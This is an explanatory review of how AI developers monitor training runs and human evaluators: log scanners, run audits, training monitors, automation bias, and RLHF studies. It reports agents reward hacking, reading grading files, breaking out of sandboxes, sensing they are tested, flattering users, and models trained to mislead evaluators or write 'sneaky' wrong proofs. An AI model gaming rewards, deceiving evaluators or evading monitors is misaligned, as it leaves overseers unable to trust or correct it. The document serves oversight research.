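Dubois, Zorer and colleagues (2026), in *Seven Simple Steps for Log Analysis in AI Systems*, set out a method for searching large numbers of records. They wrote it mainly for tests of finished models, but most of it applies equally well to training episodes. Their term for any automated search is a scanner, which can be a simple keyword match or an AI model with written instructions. The steps are:

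1. Decide what the analysis is for.
2. Put the logs into a searchable database.
3. Read some of them.
4. Turn the general question into a specific one, with signs to look for.
5. Build a scanner that detects those signs.
6. Check the scanner against human labels.
7. Use the results.

For the day-trip agent, a team with a general worry about honesty might ask a specific question, such as whether the agent states prices it never found. The scanner checks every episode for a price in the answer that appears in none of the pages the agent opened, and people read the episodes it flags. If they confirm the problem, the team corrects the scoring rule, removes the environment or goes back to a checkpoint. The team should then run the scanner on new episodes, because the agent may have found another way to get the same reward.

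People can choose which records to read in step 3 instead of sampling them at random. Dubois and colleagues suggest reading short and long records, passes and failures, and results close to the pass mark. Successes that took suspiciously few steps are worth reading because the agent may have found a shortcut. So are cases where a model solved hard tasks but failed easy ones. Reading only the beginning and end of some records lets people cover more records, though they should read others in full.

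The researchers' worked example began with a model that did unexpectedly badly on 40 computer-security exercises. They read the low-scoring attempts and found that the agent sometimes declined steps it called "too dangerous". They first searched for words such as "dangerous" and "sorry", but models refused in too many ways for this to work. They then gave an AI scanner a rubric that distinguished no refusal, partial refusal, indirect refusal and complete refusal. In early trials, the scanner sometimes carried on with the security exercise instead of grading the attempt, so they rewrote its instructions.

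The scanner scored an F1 of 0.998 at telling refusals from non-refusals on 400 labelled samples. (F1 combines the share of real cases a scanner finds with the share of its flags that are right, and 1 is perfect.) One researcher labelled the samples, which Dubois and colleagues considered enough because refusals are fairly objective. While reviewing the results, though, they noticed models that gave up and described the task as unsolvable, so they widened the definition of indirect refusal to include this. A near-perfect score measures only agreement with the labels, which can still rest on a wrong definition.

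A filter's F1 score may also be much lower on the training run than on a test set. The filter in the invented example would score 0.94 on a test set in which half the episodes were bad. On the full run, where one episode in 1,000 is bad, it would score only 0.15, because false flags on the many good episodes would far outnumber the correct flags. Teams should report the catch rate and the false-flag rate separately, and recalculate the share of flags that are correct using the rate of bad episodes they expect in training.

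Dubois and colleagues also recommend that a scanner quote the lines it relied on, since scanners sometimes report things that aren't there. People who label the test episodes shouldn't see the scanner's results first, and the team should repeat the check whenever it changes the model behind the scanner. If the scanner reports only what it detects, people also need to review a sample of what it didn't flag. Dubois and colleagues acknowledge that much of this advice comes from informal experience. For example, nobody knows how many labelled episodes a team needs or how quickly scanners get worse as records get longer.

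### Docent and Inspect Scout

Inspect Scout, one of two published tools used for much of this work, is a free program that the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) built with the company Meridian Labs. It can run scanners over thousands of records in parallel, and people can label records in the same interface to check how often the scanner's labels match theirs. UK AISI's *A pipeline for transcript analysis using Inspect Scout* lists several ready-made scanners, including ones for refusals, for signs that a model has detected it is being tested, and for attempts to use a tool that isn't available. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) advised on the design after using similar tools to find models cheating in its own tests, according to its *Analyzing Transcripts from AI Agent Evaluations*.

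Docent, made by the research organisation Transluce, summarises agents' records, groups similar ones and answers questions about them. Grouping is useful when a team doesn't yet know what to look for, because a cluster of strange episodes can give it something to investigate. Transluce reports that some users have applied Docent to training episodes to find unexpected or unwanted behaviour.

Failures that look like the model's fault may come from the environment. An early use of Docent on a set of hacking exercises showed that the agent kept calling software packages that weren't installed. Installing them raised the success rate of GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, from 68.6% to 78%. In a training run, a flaw like this would have penalized the agent for a reasonable action.

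### Regular audits in Avalon-M1

Zarov, Course and colleagues (2026), in *Avalon-M1*, describe repeated inspections of a single run. They were training a model with 120 billion parameters to work in teams of up to nine agents, across 147 environments. Every one to three days, they audited between 10,000 and 100,000 sessions, looking for four things:

- results that should be impossible, such as a session with two final scores
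- sessions lost to crashes and other technical faults
- suspicious commands or outputs, such as an attempt to read the grading files
- large groups of sessions with exactly the same score, along with the three best sessions in each environment

They reconstructed what the agents had built in the best sessions and checked what it actually did. They confirmed every finding in the raw logs before changing anything.

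A plain list of scores can reveal a lot about a training run. In one environment, agents had to build an interpreter, a program that runs other programs. An interpreter that printed "error" for every input earned 75% as much as the best honest attempt, and 53 of 225 sessions ended with exactly that score. The general remedy was to change scoring rules so that giving the same answer to every input earns roughly nothing.

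During the run, the team made 305 fixes to the code for 114 environments. In 60 of them, the environment had been giving agents some form of the reference answer, often in its feedback or error messages. In 34, the grading was wrong or the task was broken. Zarov and colleagues point out that an undeserved zero does damage too, because the model learns from it as though it had failed. They also found that blocking one kind of cheating often led agents to another, so they tried to fix the underlying weakness and not just the individual case.

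They first found many of these faults by looking at the episodes rather than by reading the environments' code, which is a strong argument for inspecting a run after it has started. But the 305 fixes can't be converted into a detection rate, since nobody knows how many faults there were in total.

### Anthropic's monitoring of its own runs

Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (April 2026) describes two layers of checks for Claude Mythos Preview. Before training, the company examined environments for reward hacks and for instructions that didn't match what the scoring rule rewarded. It separately checked for tasks that might encourage a model to seek power or resources, and people reviewed the highest-scoring environments and found nothing concerning. During training, automated monitors examined the episodes.

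The first layer found and fixed numerous faults, but Anthropic didn't measure how well it worked, and some flawed environments still entered training. Anthropic tested a key part of the second layer on realistic reward hacks and on datasets known to cause bad behaviour. The monitor reliably detected all the datasets and about 90% of the hacks. A hack counted as detected if the monitor flagged it often enough to raise a severe alert, so the 90% refers to kinds of hack rather than individual episodes. This measure suits training because a trick that earns reward tends to spread. If a trick appeared 1,000 times, a monitor that flagged one instance in ten would produce about 100 flags. Anthropic concluded that the monitoring provided strong but imperfect visibility into the kinds of problem it already knew about.

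Anthropic doesn't train its models against these monitors. If the reward depended on a monitor's output, a model could learn to avoid being flagged without behaving better, and the company would lose its independent check. When a monitor reveals a problem, staff look for the cause, build a small separate test that reproduces it, and create the corrective training data from a source other than the monitor or the test.

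According to the August update quoted above, the system was struggling by spring 2026 because Anthropic was producing environments faster than it could check them. Anthropic had also accidentally trained on reasoning traces in some runs. In April, the company froze changes to its environments for about a month and rebuilt the review process. It flagged more than 10% of the environments during the freeze and reinstated them only after repairs.

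Anthropic found that human reviewers had sometimes dismissed correct flags as false alarms, which left flawed environments in training longer. It has been tightening the rules for dismissing a flag. After security incidents in July, it also paused higher-risk training environments for several weeks and added a classifier to monitor for attempts to break out of them.

Anthropic again relies partly on monitoring during training for its newest models, Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, alongside transcript reviews, outside testing and research on the models' internal workings, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026). Both models were more likely than other recent Claude models to suspect they were being tested, which Anthropic says makes their behaviour in real use harder to predict. The company presents its alignment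 case for them as a list of changes since earlier reports. thezvi, in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, likes this format but fears that old arguments could stay in use for too long as each small change is dismissed. A team that compares each checkpoint only with the previous one runs a similar risk, which it could reduce by also comparing each with a fixed early checkpoint.

### Changing a run while it continues

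Acting on a problem found during an inspection usually takes code written for that particular run. *Interactive Training 2* (Zhang, Pan and colleagues, 2026) introduces a general interface for this, released in July. The training program declares which settings people may change and which actions they may request, such as running an evaluation, saving a checkpoint or stopping. A person, a script or an AI agent submits a request, and the program carries it out at a safe point between training steps.

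Suppose a researcher sees the error on a test set levelling off. She lowers the learning rate, which controls how much each training step changes the model, from 0.00003 to 0.00002, and requests an evaluation and a checkpoint. The screen shows the charts next to a journal that records each request, who made it, when, and whether it succeeded. If the score jumps the following day, she can check the journal to see whether someone changed a setting just before.

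The interface worked with five quite different training programs. Scores improved in all five examples, but Zhang and colleagues say these weren't controlled comparisons. GPT-5.5 made the automated decisions in the recorded runs, so those runs provide no evidence about how well people steer training with the interface. The designers also warn that limits on settings can't guarantee safe choices, and that high-stakes runs would need approval steps and a plan for reversing changes.

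### Turning internal activity into text

Episodes record only what the model wrote and did. A newer approach is to examine the numbers inside the model as it works. Anthropic has trained Claude to translate these numbers into readable text with what it calls natural language autoencoders. An autoencoder learns to compress data and then rebuild it from the compressed version, which in this case is ordinary language. Such text could show someone inspecting a run that the model had detected a flaw in the scoring rule, even if its reasoning trace never mentioned one.

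Anthropic says that understanding a model's inner workings in plain language makes unsafe behaviour and dishonest reasoning easier to detect. Evaluators can check an assistant's quote from a timetable by opening the timetable, but they can't easily check a plain-language description of internal activity, because they have only thousands of numbers to check it against. It is safer to treat the description as a reason to inspect an episode than as a finding about it. If it suggests that the agent knew a price was a guess, the evaluator can at least check whether the agent ever found the price.

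### Whether people judge better with these tools

No published work tests whether these tools make people more accurate. Dubois and colleagues measured how well a scanner matches human labels, Anthropic measured what its monitor detects, and Zhang and colleagues checked that requests work and leave a record. Better detection doesn't guarantee better decisions, since reviewers have dismissed correct flags.

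A team could test this directly by taking 200 flagged episodes, half of them with confirmed faults, and randomly assigning reviewers to see the raw record, the lines the scanner quoted, or those lines with its verdict. The team would count the faults reviewers dismissed and the good episodes they judged faulty. The fact-checking experiments suggest that quoted lines might help while verdicts encourage over-reliance, but a long run of false alarms could lead reviewers to rely on the scanner too little.

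The mix of episodes would therefore matter a lot. In the invented run, about 11 flags are false for every real one, so a reviewer who dismissed every flag unread would be right 92% of the time.

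## Organising the evaluator's work to reduce automation bias

Psychologists studying how people use automated advice in cockpits found that a good aid improves people's results overall but makes them worse at handling the cases where it fails. Reminding them to check its advice does little good.

### Two kinds of error

Automation bias produces errors of omission and errors of commission. In an omission error, someone misses a problem because the aid didn't point it out, as when an evaluator overlooks a false claim that the assistant didn't flag. In a commission error, someone follows a wrong instruction from the aid without checking it, or despite evidence against it, as when an evaluator rejects a good answer because of the assistant's bad criticism.

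*Does automation bias decision-making?* (Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, 1999) compared people doing a simulated flight task with and without an automated aid. Skitka's report to NASA, *Automation*, gives the details of what appears to be the same experiment. Eighty students used a joystick to track a moving target, pressed a button when they passed points on a map, and reset gauges that entered a red zone. Half also had an aid that signalled when to press something. The experimenters warned this half that the aid could be wrong, but said the map and gauges were always right.

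| Events | Correct without the aid | Correct with the aid |
|---|---|---|
| 88 that the aid handled correctly | 82% | 94% |
| 6 that the aid failed to announce | 97% | 59% |
| 6 where the aid gave a wrong instruction | – | 35% |
| All 100 | 84% | 89% |

On the six unannounced events, any response counted as correct, so the rows aren't comparable. Only one student resisted all six wrong instructions, and nearly a quarter followed all six. The students thought the aid was imperfect, guessing on average that it announced 81% of events, when it actually announced 94%. Those who felt that the aid let them hand over responsibility made more errors of both kinds.

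Goddard, Roudsari and Wyatt (2011) warn in *Automation bias*, a review centred on healthcare, that most studies of decision aids show better overall performance but often overlook the new errors the aids introduce. This is a particular problem in oversight, where the main reason to employ a person is to catch the AI's errors.

### Workload and experience

*Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (Parasuraman and Manzey, 2010) reports that people are most likely to stop monitoring an automated system when other tasks compete for their attention, as operating the joystick did in the flight task. Filling in six rating scales and writing a justification while a timer runs probably competes for an evaluator's attention in a similar way.

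Experience reduces automation bias but does not eliminate it. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions that they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Very experienced radiologists rated 82.3% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 45.5% when it was wrong. For inexperienced radiologists, the figures were 79.7% and 19.8%.

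These drops combine the help people got from good suggestions with the harm from bad ones, so they overstate the harm. The researchers also made up the suggestions, so a real product might make different mistakes. Still, a company can't assume that hiring experts will solve the problem.

### How suggestions change the labels

Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025), in *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, tested what happens when people review a model's labels on a task that often has no single right answer. They mainly used 200 quotations from community conversations in New York about COVID-19 and vaccination. Five crowdworkers read each quotation and chose any labels that applied from a list of 20, such as "Mistrust or Skepticism". A label counted if at least three of the five chose it.

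One group worked without help. The others saw GPT-4's labels in one of three forms: a plain list, the same list marked as coming from AI, or labels already highlighted on the answer form. The researchers also repeated parts of the experiment with another model, Llama 3.1, and with quotations from Boston. In total, 410 people took part, and each used only one version.

| New York quotations | No suggestions | GPT-4's suggestions |
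|---|---|---|
| Average time per quotation | 54 seconds | 66 to 79 seconds |
| GPT-4's labels that at least three of five people also chose | 40% | 81% to 87% |
| GPT-4's labels that all five people also chose | 8% | 28% to 38% |
| GPT-4's F1 score, with people's labels as ground truth | 0.47 | 0.79 |

The suggestions didn't save time, though people may have spent some of the extra seconds answering an added question about how helpful the suggestions were. People who saw suggestions felt more confident and thought they understood the task better, but they failed simple comprehension checks about as often as people who didn't. Telling people that the labels came from AI made little difference, while highlighting the labels in advance produced the most unanimous agreement.

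The last row of the table should worry anyone who uses human labels to measure a model. GPT-4's labels were the same in both columns, and its score rose only because people's labels had moved closer to them. (The 0.79 comes from the plain-list version.) Llama's score rose from 0.44 to 0.79 in the same way. A company that measured its model this way could report a large improvement without having changed the model.

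The shift would also have changed a researcher's conclusions about the community. Without suggestions, the crowd found 4 quotations in which people based their vaccine decisions on data, compared with 19 when it was shown the plain list of suggestions.

We can't be certain which labels were better, because the crowdworkers had no special knowledge of the subject and GPT-4 may have noticed things they missed. However, Llama's labels matched GPT-4's better (0.62) than the unaided crowd's (0.44), so the two models may have shared an interpretation that people didn't. Schroeder and colleagues also point out that suggestions make evaluators agree with each other more. Here the high agreement came partly from everyone copying the same list, so it is weaker evidence of good labels than teams often assume.

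Preference judgements in RLHF are subjective too. If the screen shows which condolence message an assistant rated as kinder, the reward model may learn the assistant's preferences.

### Saving effort or anchoring

One explanation for automation bias, proposed by Vasconcelos and colleagues in 2023, is that people check less when checking seems to take more effort than it is worth. If so, over-reliance should fall when checking becomes easier or mistakes have worse consequences. The other explanation is anchoring, in which the first plausible answer people see pulls their judgement towards it. In that case, the order of the screens should matter a lot, and people should drift towards the suggestion even when they are careful and well paid.

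There is evidence for both explanations. The review *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* reports that people defer to AI more when its output is harder to verify, as the effort explanation predicts. Omission errors are also difficult to explain by anchoring, since an aid that outputs nothing gives people no answer to anchor on.

However, Schroeder and colleagues' participants took longer with suggestions and still adopted them, and a bonus didn't make DeepMind's fact-checkers significantly more accurate. In the flight task, checking an instruction took only a glance at a gauge, although that meant looking away from the moving target. The highlighted labels fit either explanation, because they were both a strong anchor and the option that needed the fewest clicks.

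Alberdi (2009) argues that errors people attribute to complacency often come from more complex reasoning under uncertainty, and that how someone uses a computer's help depends on the details of each decision. Accepting advice can also be sensible when the assistant is usually right and the evaluator doesn't know the answer.

A team could test the two explanations by showing all evaluators the assistant's verdict first and giving half of them a link to the exact passage that settles the question. The link should prevent most of the wrong acceptances if evaluators were saving effort, but few if they were anchoring. If anchoring is the cause, the team would do better to change when the verdict appears.

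### Remedies and their costs

Asking evaluators for their own answer before they see the AI's suggestion addresses both causes, because they have to do the work and have nothing to anchor on. This is one of several "cognitive forcing functions", designs that make people think before they accept advice. In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) found that such designs reduced over-reliance significantly compared with explaining the AI's recommendation. People who enjoy thinking hard benefited most. People tended to like and trust the designs less if those designs led to better performance.

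The main drawback is time, since every item needs a full human judgement and the assistant no longer saves any. People may also stick with their first answer, as many did in the hotel-review experiment.

A cheaper version never shows evaluators the model's suggestion. *WhoSaidIt* (Gao, Monroe and colleagues, 2026) describes how the language-learning company Duolingo labelled what short sentences reveal about the speaker, such as that someone who mentions their grandchildren is probably elderly. Annotators chose their labels before anyone considered the model's output. The company then selected sentences to label again, including about two where the model disagreed with the existing label for every one where it agreed. A senior expert reviewed some of the remaining disagreements and kept the annotator's label unless there was clear evidence against it. Gao and colleagues designed the process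 partly to reduce anchoring, but they didn't test whether it did.

An interface can require evaluators who reject an answer to mark the faulty line. A second person can then check the objection quickly, and evaluators will find it harder to present a vague suspicion they got from the AI assistant as a finding. But if rejecting takes three clicks and accepting takes one, tired evaluators will accept more answers. Accepting should therefore require similar effort, such as marking the passage that supports the most important claim. This remedy is plausible but needs testing with evaluators.

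If the interface hides the assistant on a random tenth of items, the team can compare assisted and unassisted verdicts every week, even without ground truth. A simple count would have revealed the jump from 4 to 19 quotations in Schroeder and colleagues' study. The unassisted items also keep evaluators in practice at working alone, but evaluators lose any help the assistant would have given on them.

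**Planted errors and feedback.** Planting items with known errors lets the team see whether evaluators are still checking and tell them whether they were right, which it can do for few other items. It may also keep evaluators alert by reminding them that the assistant fails. In Skitka's figures, the more often students thought the aid gave wrong instructions, the fewer of those instructions they followed (a correlation of −0.44), although her text describes the opposite relationship. The causation could also run the other way, since students who checked more would have noticed more failures. Each planted item uses up a judgement that adds nothing to the training data, and if the errors all look alike, evaluators will learn to recognise them.

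General warnings are easier to add but less effective. In Skitka's second experiment, adding the word "Verify" to every instruction had no effect, and neither did telling people in training that they must check. Training that explained omission and commission errors reduced commission errors from 3.84 to 2.59 out of six, but didn't reduce omission errors.

The same experiment tested whether a second person reduces errors by comparing 48 people working alone with 48 pairs. The second person was supposed to help monitor the screen but also had arithmetic problems to do. Pairs made about as many errors of both kinds as individuals. Each pair shared a display and an aid. For the same reason, voting doesn't remove errors that come from a shared assistant.

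A second evaluator who hasn't seen the assistant's verdict should be more useful. With the earlier invented display A and an assistant that is right on 80 of 100 items, evaluators agree with the assistant on about 85 items and are wrong on 11 of those. A second evaluator who judged the 85 items independently and was right 75% of the time would disagree on about 27 of them, including 8 of the 11 errors. The team would pay for 85 extra judgements and 27 third opinions to find 8 mistakes, which may be worth it for medical advice but probably not for limericks.

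### A sample task sequence

For the tenant's question about leaving her lease early, a team could combine these remedies as follows:

1. The evaluator reads the question and the model's answer, with the lease available, and gives a provisional verdict and a confidence rating.
2. The interface shows the clauses that the assistant found, without its verdict.
3. The evaluator confirms or changes the verdict. To reject the answer, they mark the wrong claim. To accept it, they mark the clause that supports the claim about the exit fee.
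4. If the assistant disagrees, the interface now shows its criticism, and the evaluator can change the verdict again.
5. If they still disagree, a second evaluator judges the answer without seeing either verdict.

The system records the verdict at each stage. On one item in ten, it skips steps 2 and 4. About one item in twenty contains a planted error, and the evaluator learns the right answer after submitting a final verdict. Showing only evidence in step 2 should limit over-reliance, although in DeepMind's study this benefit nearly disappeared once people had practice.

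If the team wants to measure the model's accuracy as well as train it, it should keep a set of verdicts from step 1 that no AI suggestion has influenced. The full sequence is untested, and for a quick comparison of two short answers, the extra work would far outweigh the benefit. A team could start with the provisional verdict and the unassisted items, then add the other steps only if it finds a problem in the data.

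### Time limits and hidden AI use

These measures only work if evaluators have time to check. One communications expert, speaking anonymously, told the news site bianet that the client on her project for a leading AI lab had drastically cut the time allowed per task, and that she and her colleagues weren't paid for tasks that ran over. A Guardian article, reposted as *The Guardian Did the Right Thing (and I’m Even Mentioned in It)*, describes similar pressure on a contractor who rated Google's AI products and had to complete dozens of tasks a day, each within ten minutes.

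Suppose reading the answer about the lease takes three minutes and checking the clause takes four. An evaluator can do both within a ten-minute limit. If the client cuts the limit to five minutes and doesn't pay for tasks that run over, an evaluator who checks the clause earns nothing for the task.

Some evaluators use their own AI tools to do the work. Cox (2026) reported in 404 Media's *People Training OpenAI’s AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI* that contractors on OpenAI projects had been fired for this. Cox spoke to three contractors and obtained internal documents. According to one document, such projects can include more than ten thousand people. One contractor said that people use AI "all the time" and that it is the quickest way to get removed. Another, who admitted using it, said they needed "a little boost" and felt no joy in the work. Mercor, which supplies some of the contractors,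 said it immediately removes anyone it confirms has used AI. OpenAI gave no detailed reply, according to IBTimes Australia's *OpenAI Contractors Fired for Using AI on ChatGPT Training Work*.

A careful interface can't stop evaluators from using an outside chatbot, because it controls only one window on their screen. The provisional verdict in step 1 may have come from a chatbot, and evaluators may also have used one on items shown without the assistant. The contractors who review other people's work look for repetitive wording, AI-style punctuation and very fast completion. They are not allowed to use AI detectors, which their instructions describe as unreliable, or to tell evaluators why they suspect them, since that would make AI use easier to hide. The secrecy is understandable, but it leaves an honest evaluator under suspicion without useful feedback.

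A fourth contractor, who had worked for various AI companies, told Cox they either chose responses at random or deliberately picked the worst. Planted items would catch both behaviours if each person judged enough of them. If a team pays by the task and sets tight limits, the results may also show that the underlying problem is its working conditions.

### Eight tutors and a teaching assistant

*What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work* (Faas, Dargasz and colleagues, 2026) reports a study of people doing oversight as part of their normal job. Eight tutors on a university statistics course spent three months reviewing conversations between 159 students and an AI teaching assistant. Each tutor had to comment on at least five conversations a week. The researchers sat in on 12 weekly meetings, ran two workshops and gave out four questionnaires.

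The tutors found the workload manageable, but the task was repetitive and they couldn't tell whether their comments had any effect. One said that the problem was not the time it took but that it was "time-consuming for the wrong reasons". In week 9, the researchers made six changes:

| Change | What happened |
|---|---|
| A filter for choosing which conversations to review | Tutors valued the control and found the work less monotonous |
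| A page for sharing conversations with other tutors | It created a sense of community |
| Comments on the tutors' own feedback | Tutors liked them but wanted them more often and sooner |
| A way to save conversations for later | Little discussed; one tutor used it to collect cases to talk over with colleagues |
| Messages to students | Some tutors used them to point out specific mistakes, but students couldn't reply |
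| One update to the AI, based on the tutors' feedback | It made the work feel more meaningful, but tutors wanted continuous updates |

After the changes, seven of the eight tutors reported a greater sense of mastery. They still didn't know whether their feedback mattered, and Faas and colleagues conclude that an interface can't fix this if nobody regularly acts on the feedback. The tutors had used the new interface for only about three weeks, and the study measured their experience, not whether they caught more of the AI's mistakes.

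Two of the popular features could harm the data if a team copied them unchanged. Evaluators who choose their own conversations will pick interesting ones, so dull failures may go unread. A company could assign most conversations at random and let evaluators choose the rest. A shared page can also anchor evaluators on each other's opinions, so it should show a conversation only to evaluators who have already judged it.

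Some of the difficulty came from the lack of an agreed standard for how the assistant should behave, not from the interface. The tutors disagreed with each other, and one noticed treating something as a problem in one conversation and its opposite as a problem in another. Faas and colleagues argue that an interface can display a standard and show tutors where they differ, but the people responsible for the system have to set the standard. Until someone decides how much a hint may give away, for example, two careful tutors using the same interface can reach opposite verdicts on the same conversation.

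## Whether better judgements produce a better model

Most experiments on oversight interfaces stop once they have measured how often people were right. They don't train a model on the resulting labels, so they can't show that better judgements lead to a better model. (Studies of step labels did train models, but they compared kinds of label, not screens.)

McAleese and colleagues, whose critic helped contractors find more bugs, would have liked to train one model on labels from contractors with a critic and another on labels from contractors without one, then compare the code the two models write. They judged this experiment too expensive. They also say the assisted labels might turn out worse, because "new consistent biases in labels may degrade RLHF performance". Consistent errors can do much more damage than random ones, and an accuracy figure doesn't show which kind the labels contain.

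### Random errors and consistent ones

Suppose careful evaluators would prefer answer A to answer B with probability $P$, and slips of the mouse flip a share $e$ of all labels, whichever answer is better. The recorded label then favours A with probability

$$P' = (1-e)P + e(1-P) = e + (1-2e)P$$

If $P$ is 0.8 and $e$ is 0.2, then $P'$ is 0.68. The preference looks weaker, but A is still preferred. As long as $e$ is below one half, a higher $P$ always gives a higher $P'$, so the order stays the same. When $e$ is exactly one half, the labels contain no information. Christiano and colleagues assumed that people choose at random 10% of the time, which corresponds to $e$ = 0.05.

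Random errors mainly make labelling more expensive. They multiply the distance between $P$ and one half by $1-2e$, so for close calls the team needs about $1/(1-2e)^2$ times as many labels, or 2.8 times as many at $e = 0.2$.

Now suppose evaluators don't slip but respond to two things, whether an answer is right and whether it sounds confident. A reward model trained on their choices might give these scores:

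| | Hedged wording | Confident wording |
|---|---|---|
| Right answer | 1 | 2.5 |
| Wrong answer | 0 | 1.5 |

By the Bradley–Terry formula, these evaluators pick the right answer 73% of the time when both answers are hedged or both are confident. They pick it only 38% of the time when it is hedged and the wrong answer is confident. If each answer is equally likely to be hedged or confident, their overall accuracy is 69%.

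Another group might ignore the wording but make careless mistakes on 31% of pairs. This group would also be 69% accurate, so an ordinary accuracy test wouldn't distinguish the two. But its labels would reward a model only for being right, while the first group's labels reward confident wording more than being right. Collecting more labels from the first group would measure that bias more precisely without reducing it.

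The harm done by evaluators' bias towards confident answers depends on what the model is able to learn. Answers that are both right and confident score highest, so training still pushes the model towards the truth on questions it can answer. When it can't answer a question, it can raise its score only by making a wrong answer sound confident. The bias therefore does most harm on hard questions, where evaluators are also least likely to notice that an answer is wrong.

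Agreement with the user is a real example of such a feature. *Do Large Language Models Get Caught in Hofstadter-Mobius Loops?* (2026) describes an earlier analysis of Anthropic's preference data, which found that evaluators were more likely to prefer answers that matched the user's beliefs. Training on such preferences sometimes sacrificed truthfulness for agreement. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an excessively flattering update to its GPT-4o model.

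A team can look for these errors before training anything by calculating evaluators' accuracy separately for pairs in which the wrong answer is more confident, longer or more agreeable. In the invented example, this would reveal the 38%.

### Wrong answers that became more convincing

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024) describes the best-known experiment on how RLHF affects evaluators. Wen, Zhong and colleagues compared people's judgements of a model's outputs from before and after RLHF training. In one task, the model chose between two answers to a question about a QuALITY story and argued for its choice. The 35 evaluators had three minutes to decide whether the answer was right, with the story available. In the other task, ten students with Python experience had ten minutes to judge whether a program was correct, and could run it on their own tests.

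For the story questions, the researchers tried two reward models. One learned from human judgements of arguments about such stories. The other was more general and learned from votes on Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare two models' answers. For programming, they had too few human judgements to train a reward model, so they used an automatic substitute that rewarded a program for passing the two easiest tests. They based this on a pilot in which people wrote an average of 2.4 simple tests per program. The substitute's results correlated with people's judgements (0.59) almost as well as those judgements correlated with each other (0.63).

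| | Stories, specific reward model | Stories, general reward model | Programming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluators' error rate, before training | 42.9% | 40.8% | 31.3% |
| Evaluators' error rate, after training | 58.5% | 48.2% | 45.7% |
| Wrong outputs accepted, before | 41.0% | 46.7% | 29.6% |
| Wrong outputs accepted, after | 65.1% | 70.2% | 47.9% |
| Rise in approval, in points | 6.0 | 9.4 | 14.3 |

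Approval rose, but the outputs were barely more correct. With the specific reward model, evaluators did worse than chance.

The rows on wrong outputs show false-positive rates, the share of wrong outputs that people accepted. Wen and colleagues calculated them only on questions the model got wrong both before and after training, so the increase can't come from the trained model failing on a different, trickier set of questions. Evaluators weren't trying less hard either, since they spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs (558 seconds versus 540) and wrote slightly more tests.

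Evaluators' comments help explain what had changed. On the stories, the trained model was better at inventing evidence and stuck to one line of argument, whereas the untrained model sometimes began by defending one answer and ended by defending the other. The trained model's wrong programs had fewer helper functions and more tangled logic, so evaluators gave up reading them and relied on tests. One of these programs passed every test the evaluators wrote but only 26.8% of the full set. The untrained model's program for the same problem passed 58.3% of the full set, but its layout was clear enough for evaluators to find the fault.

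The researchers also trained models on true correctness. Those models became more accurate and misled people far less. But human approval rose only slightly or fell, partly because the arguments about the stories had become less convincing and evaluators often answered "unsure". A team that relied on these evaluators would have seen little benefit in training on true correctness and would have approved the training that misled the evaluators.

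### What the reward model couldn't see

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026), in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, inspected the experiment's code and found serious faults. During training, the program cut every story to its first 482 tokens, though the stories averaged about 5,000. GPT-4o judged that in 86% to 88% of cases the truncated text didn't contain enough information to answer the question. The reward models weren't given the story, so they could only score how plausible an argument sounded.

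The model was thus in the same position as the invented agent that can't find the right answer and gains only by sounding confident. When Chandna and colleagues reran the original training, the model chose the same answer letter, A or B, about 98% of the time and argued for it.

They then supplied the full stories, switched to a newer model and let it reason before answering. This time, training with the general reward model raised accuracy from 49% to 72%. When they kept the other changes but cut the stories again, the model hardly learned anything, although its accuracy no longer fell as the reward rose. The original result therefore seems to depend on several details of the set-up.

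Wen, the lead researcher on the original experiment, told Chandna and colleagues that judges in earlier debate research hadn't seen the full stories either, and that limited information is realistic. They reply that those judges had other aids, and that no developer would knowingly train a model on questions it lacked the text to answer. Their criticism is convincing for the story questions.

However, the researchers didn't repeat the human study, so nobody knows whether the 28% of answers that were still wrong had become more convincing. They also didn't retrain the programming model. Its training code truncated around a third of the problem descriptions and limited programs to 384 tokens, which may have encouraged dense code that people find hard to read. The researchers accept the general claim that training on human approval creates an incentive to mislead, and say this has happened in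 real products, but through feedback from users rather than paid evaluators.

Showing evaluators the sources improves their labels, but the reward model must receive the same sources to make full use of those labels. Suppose evaluators reject an answer about a lease because they opened clause 22 and found an exit fee. If the reward model receives only the question and the answer, it can't learn to check clause 22. However accurate the evaluators were, it can learn only what rejected answers tend to sound like.

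### Training for answers that are easy to check

A developer can also reward the model for answers that people find easy to check. In *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) tried this at OpenAI with school maths problems. They call an answer legible if a reader can follow it well enough to spot any errors.

In one experiment, a model rewarded only for correct final answers became very accurate, but its solutions grew longer, worked through each problem in several ways and eventually became largely unintelligible. Contractors with 45 seconds per solution judged them less accurately and more slowly than solutions from before the training. The contractors' accuracy fell most on problems the model couldn't solve reliably.

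The alternative method uses a much smaller model as a checker. In the main run, the checker had about a thousandth of the larger model's computing power in its initial training. Each round works like this:

1. The checker learns to tell correct solutions from incorrect ones.
2. The larger model practises two roles. In the helpful role, it should write correct solutions that convince the checker. In the sneaky role, it should write incorrect ones that convince the checker.
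3. The new solutions join the checker's training data for the next round.

If $V$ is the checker's score for a solution minus the average score for that batch, the larger model's reward is

$$R = \begin{cases} V & \text{if } V > 0 \text{ and the solution fits the role} \\ -V & \text{if } V > 0 \text{ and it does not} \\ -1 & \text{if } V \le 0 \end{cases}$$

A solution fits the helpful role if it is correct and the sneaky role if it is incorrect. In the helpful role, a correct solution still gets −1 if it is less convincing than average.

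Over several rounds, contractors became faster and more accurate at judging the helpful solutions. By the end, these were as easy to judge as solutions from before training, and the model solved many more problems. But it solved fewer than the model trained only for correct answers, a shortfall that Kirchner and colleagues call a legibility tax. In *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games*, Kim and Lee (2026) put its accuracy at 60%, compared with 80% for the model trained only for correct answers.

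Contractors also became worse at judging the sneaky solutions, though this result comes from a pilot study with design flaws. If the result holds, the sneaky model could supply subtle planted errors for testing interfaces.

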